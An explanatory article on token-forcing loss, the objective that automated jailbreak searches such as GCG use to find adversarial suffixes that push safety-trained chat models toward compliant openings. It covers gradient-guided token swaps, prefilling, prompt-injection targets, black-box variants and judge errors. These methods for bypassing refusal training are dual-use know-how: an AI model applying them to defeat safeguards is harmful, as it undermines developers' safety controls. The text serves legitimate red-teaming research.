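# Token-forcing loss as an objective for adversarial prompts

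## What is a token-forcing loss, and what problem does it solve?

A token-forcing loss measures how unlikely a language model is to produce a chosen text in answer to a given prompt, so a lower loss means the text is more likely. Researchers who test the safety training of chat models use it to guide automated searches for adversarial prompts, which are inputs that make a model behave in a way its developers trained it not to. The chosen text is usually only the opening of an answer, such as "Sure, here is", but the tester cares about what follows.

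A language model reads text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write an answer, a program picks a token from that distribution, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer $y$ of $n$ tokens to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

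Chat models are language models that developers have trained further to follow instructions and to refuse some requests. Given the kind of request it was trained to refuse, a chat model assigns nearly all the probability to answers such as "I cannot help with that" and a small but nonzero probability to answers that comply. Every token of the prompt affects that small probability. A tester who has the model's weights can therefore leave the request unchanged, append a short suffix, and search for suffix tokens that shift probability from refusing to complying. The suffix need not make sense to a human reader. The search needs a score to rank suffixes, but the obvious score is unusable.

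### The real goal

In a harmless example, developers have trained a library's chat assistant to refuse to write limericks. A suffix added to a request for a limerick about otters works if the assistant writes any limerick about otters.

Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrefix*, write this goal down exactly. Suppose a judge, human or automatic, marks each response as a success or a failure, and let $S$ be the set of all successes. With $x_s$ for the request followed by suffix $s$, the tester wants

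$$\min_{s} \; -\log \sum_{y \in S} p(y \mid x_s)$$

The sum is the probability that the model gives a successful answer. Taking the negative logarithm turns maximizing this probability into minimizing a loss, without changing which suffix is best. In *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) start from the average judge score over everything the model might answer. They show that this average is the probability of a harmful response if the judge's score is a well-calibrated probability of harm.

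Nobody can compute the sum. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows more than $10^{447}$ different hundred-token answers, and even the tiny fraction that are limericks about otters is too large to list. No formula picks them out either, because membership in $S$ depends on the judge, and each kind of judge gives a slightly different $S$. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) assumes a yes-or-no judge function because deciding whether a response is objectionable is hard and often subjective. It names several versions in common use: a search for a fixed string in the response, a second language model, human labels, and a trained classifier.

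Sampling doesn't solve this when compliance is rare. The tester could generate some answers, judge them and average the scores, but if the assistant complies once in a million times, a hundred samples will almost always contain no success, for this suffix and for every neighbouring one, so the search can't tell which suffix is better. *From Expected Harmfulness to Likelihood* (2026) describes this early stage, in which nearly all samples are benign and provide little information about the gradient, the direction in which small changes to the input would improve the score. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) explains that differentiating a judge's verdict on a long response would also require generating every token of it and then propagating derivatives back through as many runs of the model as the response has tokens.

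### The surrogate

Carlini and colleagues' answer was a surrogate objective, a quantity that one can compute and optimise in place of the real goal. The tester picks a target text $t$ of $m$ tokens and raises its probability alone:

$$L(s) = -\log p(t \mid x_s) = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p(t_i \mid x_s, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

This is the token-forcing loss. For the library assistant, the target might be "Sure, here is a limerick about otters". Because the tester fixes the target in advance, one run of the model over the prompt and target gives every probability in the sum, without generating a response or using a judge to score it. The name comes from *FLRT* (Thompson and Sklar, 2024), which averages the loss over the target tokens, whereas others sum it. *Snare* (2026), a paper on a defence, still presents it as the loss that suffix attacks typically minimise.

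How does it relate to the real goal? The probability of an opening equals the summed probability of all complete responses that start with it, as Zhu and colleagues point out. So the surrogate swaps one enormous set of responses for another, and the second sum happens to be cheap. The two sets overlap without coinciding. A limerick that begins straight away with "An otter who lived" lies outside the second set. An answer that begins with the promised words and then apologises lies inside it. By the ordinary rules of probability,

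$$P(\text{success} \mid x_s) \;\ge\; p(t \mid x_s) \times P(\text{success} \mid t, x_s)$$

and token forcing acts directly only on the first factor. Suppose a suffix gives the opening a probability of 0.6. If the assistant goes on from there to a real limerick nine times in ten, at least 54% of its answers succeed. If it does so one time in ten, the guarantee shrinks to 6%, and the loss is the same in both cases. The method is a bet on the second factor, and on some models the bet fails badly.

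The opening of an answer is a better target than a complete answer, and Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) give two reasons in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Targeting a complete answer treats one output as correct when many would do, including some that the model is more likely to produce. It also ties the search to one request, whereas they wanted a suffix that works on many. Forcing only the first token is risky too, because a suffix that tells the model to forget the request and tell a joke would also make "Sure" more likely. They settled on an opening that affirms the request and repeats it.

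There is also an exact sense in which the likelihood of fixed texts is the right sort of quantity. Differentiating the real goal gives

$$\nabla \Big( -\log \sum_{y \in S} p(y \mid x_s) \Big) = \sum_{y \in S} \pi(y)\, \nabla \big( -\log p(y \mid x_s) \big), \qquad \pi(y) = \frac{p(y \mid x_s)}{\sum_{y' \in S} p(y' \mid x_s)}$$

The right-hand side is an average of token-forcing gradients, one for each complete successful response, with the most weight on the responses that are already most likely. *From Expected Harmfulness to Likelihood* proves the corresponding result for graded harmfulness scores. However, sampling from $\pi$ is hard when successes are rare. A tester who writes one opening by hand is in effect making a single guess, before the search begins, about where most of the probability in $\pi$ lies. Geisler and colleagues therefore describe the usual objective as a biased estimate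 of the real one.

### Why a compliant opening should lead to compliance

In 2023, the assumption that a model forced to begin a harmful response would continue it rested on observation. Carlini and colleagues reported that a model whose response begins with harmful output goes on producing it without further adversarial control, and Zou and colleagues described the model as switching into a kind of "mode". Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) offered an explanation in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They argue that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response and leaves the rest of the model's behaviour much as it was, which they call shallow safety alignment.

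The evidence comes from two families of open models with about seven billion parameters, Llama-2 and Gemma, tested on a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions. The safety-trained Llama-2 opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and the safety-trained Gemma with "I am unable" in 96.7%. The base models, which had no safety training, were then given the first words of a refusal and left to continue from there, a technique called prefilling. Harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for base Llama-2, depending on the words supplied, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% for base Gemma. A few words of refusal thus had most of the effect of safety training. Along harmful answers, the next-token probabilities of the trained and base models differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less afterwards.

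In the reverse experiment, which bears most directly on token forcing, Qi and colleagues prefilled the safety-trained models with the first tokens of a harmful answer. As they supplied more tokens, the share of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50%. They attribute this to the training data, because people rarely write examples in which the assistant starts to comply and then refuses. Reinforcement learning scores only responses the model itself generates, and a model that always opens with a refusal almost never generates a harmful continuation for the training to penalise.

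This supports the assumption, but the prefilled tokens came from real harmful answers, which commit a model to more than a bare "Sure, here is" does. The result shows that a model tends to continue an answer already under way, but it is weaker evidence that a model will give an answer after an opening that only promises one.

Shallowness is also not a fixed property of language models. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a staged training scheme with standard preference training and measured how strongly each suppressed the tokens of unsafe responses. Between the 20th and the 100th token, average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0 on the paper's scale, and the models also withstood prefilling better. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a usable signal of harmfulness persists late in a response, even where the text shows no sign of it. Its experiments inserted the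 tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer. A linear classifier could detect harmful content from the model's internal state at those tokens, and the signal was clearer later in the answer. Developers can therefore reduce the second factor in the inequality, but a loss computed only on the opening will not reflect that reduction.

### How the loss came about

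The search techniques are older than the problem they are now used for. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) changed single characters in news stories to fool a classifier that sorted them into four categories. Testing every possible change would have been slow, so it represented each character as a vector of zeros with a single one. The gradient with respect to that vector gave an estimate, from one forward and one backward pass, of which swap would most increase the classifier's loss. With only four possible outputs, increasing the loss is close to the actual goal of making the classifier choose a wrong category.

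Optimising over every acceptable output becomes harder as outputs grow longer. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) searched for short token sequences that work on any input, including some meant to make GPT-2, an early text generator, produce offensive text. The paper notes that optimising over the set of all such texts is infeasible, so it used thirty handwritten samples of about ten tokens each. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used a similar search to find prompts that bring out what a model has learned about, for example, the sentiment of film reviews. It could optimise a sum over a whole set of acceptable answers because each answer was a single token.

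In *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) turned to outputs of several tokens. They required the model to produce exactly the given output while always choosing the most likely next token. That condition has no useful gradient, so they maximised the output's log-probability instead. If the whole output has a probability of at least 0.5, an exact match is guaranteed, because each token must also have a probability of at least 0.5 and no other token can be more likely. In practice, they often got an exact match at much lower probabilities.

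Early search methods still mostly failed on aligned chat models. In June 2023, Carlini and colleagues tested two of them, including Jones and colleagues' ARCA, on targets of one to three toxic tokens. The best success rate was 84% on GPT-2 and 8% on Vicuna, a chat model with safety training. They did not attribute the low rate to safety training, because the same methods also failed in cases where they knew a working input existed. A month later, Zou and colleagues published Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). At each step, GCG considers replacements at every position in the suffix, while AutoPrompt considers only one position. GCG made Vicuna produce the exact target string for 88 of 100 targets, compared with 25 for AutoPrompt and none for two other methods. The paper used essentially the same loss as earlier work but improved the optimiser, the procedure that changes the suffix to lower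 the loss.

### Three uses, and what the target stands for in each

The best-known use of a token-forcing loss is to elicit content that a model would otherwise refuse to produce. In this use, the target text, such as "Sure, here is a limerick about otters", is a stand-in for the content itself.

In prompt injection, the token-forcing loss can match the attacker's real goal. A third party hides text in a document or web page that an honest user asks the model to process. *Automatic and Universal Prompt Injection Attacks against Large Language Models* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) sorts the attacker's aims into three types. With a "static" aim, the model should give one fixed response whatever the user asked, such as "Out of office" in place of a summary. The target is that response plus the token that ends an answer. The set $S$ then has one member, the surrogate and the real goal are the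 same formula, and a loss near zero means success on that input. The injected text may still fail on instructions the attacker has not seen, so Liu and colleagues minimise the loss summed over several instructions and documents. Trained on five examples, their method reached an average success rate of about 50% across datasets and aims. A "semi-dynamic" aim is a fixed message followed by a relevant answer, and a "dynamic" aim is a message woven into a relevant answer. The targets for these two aims stop partway through the response and the model has to continue as intended, so they are again stand-ins for the real goal, at least in part.

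An auditor may want to know which inputs lead a model to a given output without planning an attack. Jones and colleagues searched for prompts that GPT-2 completes with the name of a particular US senator, and here too the target output is itself the goal. They also searched for looser patterns, such as a French prompt that leads to English text. For these, the search varies the prompt and output together to maximise a score for the pattern plus the weighted log-probability of the output. The log-probability term only keeps the search to outputs that the model would actually write. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), whose software framework *TROPT* gathers such methods, list further applications, including checking for memorised training text and studying model internals.

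### What the tester needs access to

Computing gradients requires the model's weights. Ebrahimi and colleagues called this the white-box setting, as opposed to the black-box setting, in which an attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. If a black-box service returns token probabilities, a tester may still be able to compute the token-forcing loss and lower it by trial, using random search or genetic algorithms, which Ben-Tov and Sharif class as zeroth-order methods. If the service returns only text, the tester cannot compute the loss. Maus, Wong and colleagues (2023) worked under that restriction in *Black Box Adversarial Prompting for Foundation Models*. They sampled responses to each candidate prompt, scored them with an external function and minimised the average score, which is the sampling approach to the real goal. A single evaluation with five samples could take several minutes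 on a large model.

The alternative is a transfer attack, in which the tester optimises a prompt on a model whose weights are available and then tries it on another model. Using suffixes optimised on small open models, Zou and colleagues reported success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on PaLM-2 and 2.1% on Claude. These were 2023 versions that newer models have since replaced. The tester never measures the loss on the target model, so a low loss on the open model is at best indirect evidence that the prompt will succeed on the target.

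## How is the loss computed, and how does it guide the search?

To compute the loss, a tester puts the target text where the model's answer would go and records the probability the model assigns to each target token. The example in this section uses the target "The sky is green", which is false but harmless, and assumes that each word is one token.

### One run of the model

Before a chat model receives a user's message, the surrounding software inserts it into a chat template, which also contains the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and markers for where each turn begins and ends. Zou and colleagues point out that the user controls only the content of the user's turn, so the request and suffix go there. The target goes directly after the marker that opens the assistant's turn. *Claudini* (2026), a paper in which AI agents wrote new search algorithms, includes the whole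 filled-in template in its definition of the loss. Without the template, the loss would be computed on an input that the deployed model never receives.

The tester then runs the model once over the combined text. At every position, the model outputs probabilities for the next token, based only on the tokens up to that point. The output at the last token before the answer gives the probability of "The". The output at "The" gives the probability that "sky" comes next, and so on up to "green". The tester keeps these four probabilities and ignores the outputs at all other positions.

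The tester computes each number with the earlier tokens of the target already in place, whether or not the model would have written them. This is called teacher forcing, a term from language model training, where developers score each token given the true text before it rather than the model's own guesses. The tester does the same calculation but changes the prompt instead of the weights.

The last step is to take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and add up the results. A token with probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, one with probability 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.61. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes the result as the "surprise" of the target tokens. This loss is usually called cross-entropy, a measure of how far a predicted distribution is from a reference distribution. Here the reference distribution assigns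 probability 1 to the target token, so the formula reduces to that token's negative log-probability.

The loss depends on the exact model as well as the prompt. In *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models*, Najmuldeen and Mousavi (2026) added early exits to two 32-layer Llama models, so that each could answer after 15, 18 or 21 layers. They ran the same search against every exit and the full models, using two sets of requests. For both models and both sets, the loss was lowest for the full model and higher at each earlier exit.

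The loss doesn't depend on what the target means. *Claudini* uses this to test search algorithms harmlessly, with targets of ten random tokens and no request. Random tokens have no pattern to exploit, so a low loss has to come from good searching. A solution should exist whenever the suffix is longer than the target, because the suffix could be an instruction to repeat the target. Of the AI agents in the paper, only GPT-5.5 found that strategy.

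### Two suffixes compared

Suppose a search has produced two suffixes, A and B, with the following probabilities.

| Target token | Probability with A | Loss with A | Probability with B | Loss with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.35 | 1.05 |
| sky | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 1.05 |
| is | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 1.05 |
| green | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 1.05 |
| **Whole target** | **0.017** | **4.07** | **0.015** | **4.20** |

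A has the lower loss, so a search that compares the two will keep A. This ranking is correct for the whole target, because the model writes all four words 1.7% of the time with A and 1.5% of the time with B. But with A, only one answer in fifty begins with "The", compared with about one in three with B.

The gap widens under greedy decoding, where the software always picks the most likely next token. With A, some other opening word will almost certainly have a probability above 2%, so the target never appears. With B, the model writes the full target as long as no other token exceeds 35% at any of the four steps.

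Teacher forcing makes this possible. The three values of 0.95 apply after a word that the model hardly ever writes, and the calculation supplies that word however unlikely it is. Real targets probably often look like A. If safety training acts mostly on the first few tokens of a response, as Qi and colleagues argue, the later tokens of a compliant opening should be likely once the first ones are there.

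The loss still pushes the search in a useful direction from A. Raising the last three probabilities to 1 would lower the loss by only 0.15, while raising the first from 0.02 to 0.04 would lower it by 0.69, so any large improvement has to come from the first token. The problem arises if the search stops at A or discards B on the way there. Losses that weight the tokens differently can rank A and B in the opposite order.

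To find out whether the model writes the target, the tester has to let it generate. Ben-Tov and Sharif did this for 14 search methods and compared the responses with the target using BLEU, which measures how many word sequences two texts share. Methods that reached lower losses tended to produce responses closer to the target, with a rank correlation of magnitude 0.96. This suggests that the loss is a good guide on average, but the correlation is between methods, each averaged over many runs, so individual pairs like A and B can still be exceptions.

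### Sum or mean

With a single target, summing the token losses ranks the suffixes in the same order as averaging them. A's mean loss is 1.02 and B's is 1.05, so A still ranks first.

When a tester compares targets of different lengths, it matters whether the loss is summed or averaged over tokens. If every token has probability 0.5, the summed loss is 2.77 for a four-token target and 13.86 for a twenty-token target, while the mean is 0.69 for both. The sum reflects the probability of the entire text, which is about 6% for the short target and one in a million for the long one, while the mean reflects how predictable a typical token is. A tester who used the sum to choose between targets would tend to pick short ones just because they are short.

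The choice between a sum and a mean also affects a search for one suffix that works on many requests, each with its own target. Zou and colleagues start the search with one request, add another whenever the suffix succeeds on all the current ones, and rank token replacements by the total loss over the current requests. If each request's loss is a sum, a request with a twenty-token target contributes five times as many terms as one with a four-token target and may dominate the search. If each loss is a mean, the requests start with equal weight, but a token in the long target counts for a fifth as much as a token in the short one. Doubling the probability of a single token lowers the mean by 0.17 for the short target and by 0.03 for the long one.

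Published loss values are hard to interpret without knowing whether the loss is a sum or a mean over the target's tokens. For example, Geisler and colleagues describe a rule that stops the search when the loss passes a set value. If that value were 0.6 and the loss were a sum, the model would produce the target 55% of the time. If the loss were a mean over twenty tokens, the model would do so about six times in a million.

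### From a score to a search

The tester can use the loss to rank two suffixes, but still needs a way to choose which suffixes to try. With a suffix of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 30,000, there are about 600,000 ways to replace a single token, and computing the exact loss for each one takes a separate run of the model. The gradient gives an estimate of the loss for all of these replacements at once.

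Tokens are discrete, so the tester needs a way to compute a gradient for them. A model first looks up each token in a table to get its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it in later calculations, and a lookup has no derivative. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) explain the standard solution in *ADAPT*, where they use it for the harmless purpose of finding text that activates particular features inside a model. They write the token as a one-hot vector with one entry per vocabulary item, as HotFlip did for characters. Multiplying this vector by the table gives the same embedding as looking up the token, and multiplication has a derivative.

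Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TAO-Attack*, derive what the gradient means for a replacement. Let $e_i$ be the embedding of the current token at position $i$, and $e_v$ the embedding of a possible replacement $v$. A first-order approximation of the loss after the swap is

$$L(e_v) \approx L(e_i) + \nabla_{e_i} L^{\top} (e_v - e_i)$$

The gradient with respect to the one-hot entry for $v$ is $\nabla_{e_i} L^{\top} e_v$. The predicted change in the loss is this value minus $\nabla_{e_i} L^{\top} e_i$, which is the same for every candidate at that position. Sorting the vocabulary by the one-hot gradient, most negative first, therefore gives the same order as sorting by the predicted change. The subtracted term differs between positions, so the raw gradients can only be used to rank candidates for the same position in the suffix.

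GCG turns this into a loop:

1. Compute the gradient and make a shortlist of promising tokens for every position in the suffix.
2. Draw a random sample of single-token replacements from the shortlists.
3. Run the model on each changed suffix and compute its exact loss.
4. Make the replacement with the lowest exact loss, and start again.

*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) stresses that the search uses the gradient only to build the shortlist, then uses the exact loss to choose which replacement to make.

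Suppose, with invented numbers, that the current suffix B has a loss of 4.20 and the loop draws three replacements. The gradient predicts that they will lower the loss by 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, but the exact losses are 4.85, 3.70 and 4.10. The loop makes the second replacement because it gives the lowest loss. The first had the best prediction but would have raised the loss. If all three losses had been above 4.20, GCG as Zou and colleagues wrote it would still have made the replacement with the lowest loss, because it compares the candidates only with one another. The loss can therefore rise from one step to the next.

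Users send text, which the software converts into tokens, sometimes splitting it differently from how the search did. According to Geisler and colleagues, GCG also converts each candidate to text and back and discards those whose tokens change, unless every candidate's tokens change. Without this check, the search could return a low-loss token sequence that no typed message would produce.

### Why the estimate is often wrong

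A first-order approximation is reliable for small changes, but swapping one token for another rarely moves the embedding by a small amount, and the loss may curve between the two points. *GlitchMiner* (2024), which presents a method for finding tokens that models process badly, makes this objection to AutoPrompt and GCG. It describes them as relying on large samples of candidates to make up for inaccurate estimates. Its method instead searches close to the current token, where the approximation works best.

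Xu and colleagues identify a separate problem, which is that a distant token can rank high even when it is poorly aligned with the direction in which the loss falls. This happens because the predicted change depends on both alignment and distance. For example, suppose the downhill direction in two dimensions is $(1, -0.5)$. Moving by $(1, 0)$ has a predicted benefit of 1 and is about 27 degrees off the downhill direction. Moving by $(4, 4)$ has a predicted benefit of 2 but is about 72 degrees off. The second replacement ranks higher, even though the approximation is least reliable for long moves like this one.

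In *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested how much a bad gradient estimate hurts the search by altering the gradient while keeping the loss and the exact scoring the same. Each block of a language model adds the output of a module to an unchanged copy of the block's input, so the gradient flows back through both the module and the copy. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, they found that the gradients from these two routes pointed in partly opposite directions in most blocks. Halving the modules' contribution to the gradient raised the share of suffixes that produced the exact target from 54% to 72% over 100 requests. Reducing the copies' contribution instead lowered it to zero.

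Li and colleagues also note that one candidate per step would be enough if the estimate were perfectly accurate. GCG typically scores 512, and these exact evaluations account for nearly all of the computation. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization*, estimate that computing the gradient of the input takes about as much work as one extra run of the model, which is less than half a percent of a step with 512 runs. They put the total at hundreds of thousands of queries, and up to an hour for a hard request.

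Other evidence suggests that exact scoring matters more than the gradient. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's comparison, HotFlip, which takes the replacement with the best estimated loss and never computes its actual loss, did significantly worse than every other method. A method that used random numbers in place of the gradient did about as well as GCG for the same amount of computation. This second result doesn't isolate the effect of the gradient, because the random version scored only 32 candidates per step and so could take many more steps. But it shows that a search can make substantial progress by trying almost random changes and keeping the ones that score well. It also makes it plausible that a rough gradient is good enough, which is the premise of *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*. That paper's method predicts the gradient without the usual backward pass and leaves the rest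 of GCG unchanged.

Even with exact scoring, a loop that changes one token at a time can get stuck at a suffix that no single replacement improves, even though changing two tokens together would. Cardoso and colleagues found that the success of GCG depended strongly on the starting text, and that prompts they optimised in parallel often ended with very different losses. Their objective was the activation of a feature, so the effect may be larger or smaller for token forcing, but the loop can get stuck with either objective.

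For most of the search, Hu and colleagues apply ordinary gradient descent to the same token-forcing loss instead of swapping single tokens. To do this, they let each position in the suffix hold a weighted mixture of tokens, which can change by small amounts. A real prompt can't contain mixtures, however, and the loss rose sharply when they replaced each mixture with its largest component at the end. They therefore shrink the mixtures as the model gets more of the target right. If the model mispredicts $k$ of the target tokens, each position may mix about $e^k$ tokens. For a four-token target, that allows about 55 tokens when every prediction is wrong, 7 when two are wrong, and a single token when all are right, so there is little left to convert at the end.

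### What each version needs

A tester without the model's weights can't compute gradients but can still compute the full token-forcing loss, provided that the service accepts a target text in the assistant's turn and returns the probability of every token in that text. Ben-Tov and Sharif point out that a tester must meet the requirements of both the loss and the search method, so the loss still needs these probabilities even when the search needs no gradients. Without gradients, the tester can still compute each candidate's loss exactly, but has no shortlist and must find candidates by chance or by some other rule.

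Many services don't let users fill in the start of an answer. If such a service reports probabilities for the tokens it generates, the tester can look up the first target token's probability among the alternatives at the start of the response. The tester can't look up the second token's probability unless the model happens to generate the first. The loss therefore reduces to $-\log p(t_1 \mid x_s)$, a version that Ben-Tov and Sharif trace to work by Andriushchenko and colleagues.

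In the example, the first-token loss is 3.91 for A and 1.05 for B, which reverses their order and, for this pair, improves the ranking. But it gives the tester no information about the rest of the target. A third suffix that gave "The" a probability of 0.6 and each later word a probability of 0.01 would have the lowest loss of the three, 0.51, yet would produce "The sky is green" less than once in a million answers. The tester may also have no loss to compare early in the search. If the service lists only the few most likely tokens, the tester can't rank the suffixes for which "The" isn't among them.

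A tester who sees only generated text has to estimate probabilities by counting. Telling A's 1.7% from B's 1.5% would take roughly 28,000 responses to each suffix for the expected difference to reach two standard errors. With full access, one run per suffix gives both numbers exactly. A tester with only text is therefore better off scoring the responses, as Maus and colleagues did, than reconstructing the token-forcing loss from samples.

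## Does a lower loss mean a more successful attack?

Lowering the loss helps up to a point, because it makes a compliant opening more likely, and an answer that opens with a refusal rarely goes on to comply. But an attack with a low loss can still fail in two ways. The total loss can be low while the first token of the target remains improbable, so the model never writes the target. Or the model can write the target and then refuse, stop, or produce something the request didn't ask for. A better search can fix the first failure, but it doesn't directly control what the model writes after the target.

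### When the target never appears

GCG scores hundreds of candidate suffixes at every step, but at the end the tester normally tries only the one with the lowest loss. In *AmpleGCG*, Liao and Sun (2024) checked whether this discards suffixes that work. They ran GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat for one randomly chosen request, recorded the candidates' losses along the way, and tested which candidates succeeded. Suffixes with lower losses were more likely to succeed, but some of them failed, and at every step many suffixes with higher losses succeeded.

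For the low-loss failures, they then ranked each target token among all the tokens the model might write at that position, given the preceding target tokens. The target token was at or near the top from the second position on, but much further down at the first, and the model opened with a refusal and kept to it. Suffix A in the "The sky is green" example shows the same pattern.

In an attack, likely later tokens lower the loss even when the model doesn't write the first token they depend on. Liao and Sun connect this to exposure bias, a known problem in training language models. Teacher forcing trains a model to continue correct text, so the model isn't trained to continue from its own mistakes. *Don't Say No* (2024) describes the same pattern under the name "token shift". Its pilot experiment ran GCG for 500 steps, drew 50 suffixes every 25 steps and measured the success rate of each. Neither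 the most successful suffix overall nor the most successful one from the last step had the lowest loss.

Choosing a suffix by loss alone can miss many successful attacks. On 30 requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, Liao and Sun found that GCG's single lowest-loss suffix worked for 20%, while at least one of the candidates scored during the search worked for 77%. This comparison is uneven because it sets one attempt against about 200,000. A fairer one comes from their searches for a suffix that works on many requests, where they kept only the suffix with the lowest loss found so far at each step. On 100 test requests, 56 of them chosen because they had resisted earlier searches, success rose from 39% with the final suffix to 94% when they tried all 257 they had kept. Minimizing the loss therefore led the search to useful suffixes, but the loss didn't show which of them would work on a given request.

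### When the target appears and the answer still fails

In a 2025 NeurIPS study, Zhu and colleagues ran 800 GCG attacks on Llama-2, Llama-3, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2, using 50 requests and a target similar to "Sure, here is", and labelled every response by hand. A response counted as a success only if it was complete and faithful to the request, meaning on topic, detailed and realistic. They sorted the failures into direct refusals, incomplete answers and unfaithful answers. For example, the library assistant's answer would be incomplete if it wrote "Sure, here is a limerick about otters" and stopped, and unfaithful if it went on to give a biscuit recipe.

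About 90% of the attacks failed on each model, but in different ways. The percentages below come from GCG runs with the same kind of target and a 20-token suffix, scored by an automatic judge that Zhu and colleagues built.

| Model | Success | Direct refusal | Incomplete | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 13.0 | 72.3 | 0.0 | 14.6 |
| Llama-3 8B | 12.8 | 45.6 | 22.1 | 19.5 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 16.8 | 48.3 | 16.8 | 18.1 |
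| Gemma-2 9B | 11.2 | 4.0 | 17.0 | 67.8 |

The search got past a direct refusal in 96% of the attacks on Gemma-2 and 28% of those on Llama-2, but the success rates on the two models differed by less than two percentage points. Most attacks on Llama-2 failed at the opening. Gemma-2 usually gave the opening and then wrote an answer useless to an attacker.

Zhu and colleagues also grouped the hand-labelled attacks by their final loss. As the loss fell, incomplete and unfaithful answers increasingly replaced direct refusals, and the overall failure rate stayed above 80% even at the lowest losses.

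Lengthening the suffix from 20 to 40 tokens had a similar effect. The final losses were lower, and the success rate on Llama-2 doubled from 13.0% to 26.1%. But it rose only from 12.8% to 16.4% on Llama-3, barely changed on Llama-3.1, and fell from 11.2% to 9.5% on Gemma-2. So a lower loss helped most on the model where direct refusal was the main obstacle.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that newer models may respond this way because developers trained them either to avoid the standard openings or to correct course after writing them. This is a guess based on the models' behaviour, since the researchers had no access to the training data, but it fits with the other evidence that developers can extend safety training beyond the first few tokens.

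### Taking the optimiser out of the test

The search could also explain these results. GCG may not have lowered the loss far enough, or it may have found strange suffixes that disrupted the rest of the answer. To rule this out, Zhu and colleagues prefilled the target and let the model continue.

An optimiser can do no better on this objective than to make the target certain, which gives a loss of zero. Prefilling produces the same opening without a search. If attacks had been failing because the optimiser was too weak, prefilling should have made most of them succeed. Any failures that remain come from the objective, because the response already contains the whole target. In the earlier inequality, prefilling fixes $p(t \mid x_s)$ at 1 and leaves only the probability of success given the target.

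Prefilling eliminated direct refusals, but its success rate was not significantly higher than GCG's, because incomplete and unfaithful answers remained common. A bare promise to answer therefore constrains the rest of a model's answer less than the real harmful openings that Qi and colleagues supplied.

A suffix can do better than prefilling alone, because the rest of the answer depends on the prompt as well as on the opening. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) examined 1,200 GCG suffixes for a small Gemma-2 model, each optimised on a single request with the same settings. The suffixes varied widely in strength. Most of them also made prefilling more effective than random suffixes did, so they influenced the answer beyond the opening, even though the loss measures only the opening. The prefilling test still shows that a compliant opening often isn't enough,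 however reliably the search produces it.

### Prompts that dictate the opening

Thompson and Sklar ran into this problem in 2024 with Llama-2 and Phi-3, a small model from Microsoft. Some attacks failed despite a loss near zero because the model wrote the compliant opening and then refused in the same answer.

One explanation they offer is that many of the prompts the search found contained part of the target, which encouraged the model to repeat it. For the library assistant, such a suffix might amount to "begin with the words 'Sure, here is a limerick'". Copying a phrase is easy for a language model, so the suffix gets a very low loss, even though it may not make the model any more likely to write the limerick.

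A search that finds one of these prompts early can also lower the loss only slightly by moving to another, whether or not the rest of the answer complies. At a summed loss of 0.1, the model already writes the target about 90% of the time, and reducing the loss to 0.01 raises that to 99%. Thompson and Sklar report that Llama-2 was especially likely to reverse after prompts of this kind. They offer this as an observation and give no count, so it isn't clear how many low-loss failures it explains.

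A defence can also prevent attacks from succeeding even as the loss falls. On a model defended with the training method in *Snare*, the average loss kept falling as the search increased from 1,000 to 4,000 steps, but the success rate stayed at zero.

### How judges distort the picture

Every success rate depends on who or what judges the responses. People can read a few hundred responses, but larger experiments need an automatic judge, usually a language model. Zhu and colleagues compared three widely used judges with their own hand labels. On Gemma-2, about 10% of the attacks had really succeeded, but the highest estimate from existing judges was nearly 40%.

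The judges' false positives came from incomplete and unfaithful answers, never from direct refusals. One of the judges, StrongREJECT, scores responses from 0 to 1. It correctly gave 0.13 to an answer that consisted only of the opening, but gave 0.93 to a sarcastic one that turned the request into gardening advice. Zhu and colleagues think these errors may occur because developers built the judges on responses from older models, which mostly either refused outright or complied.

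As the loss falls, responses move from the category that automatic judges handle well into categories where the judges count too many responses as successes. The measured success rate can then rise when the attacks are only failing in a different way.

Overall agreement with human labels can hide the problem. On Gemma-2, the three judges agreed with the labels on 76% to 82.5% of responses. A judge that called every response a failure would have agreed on about 90%, because successes were rare.

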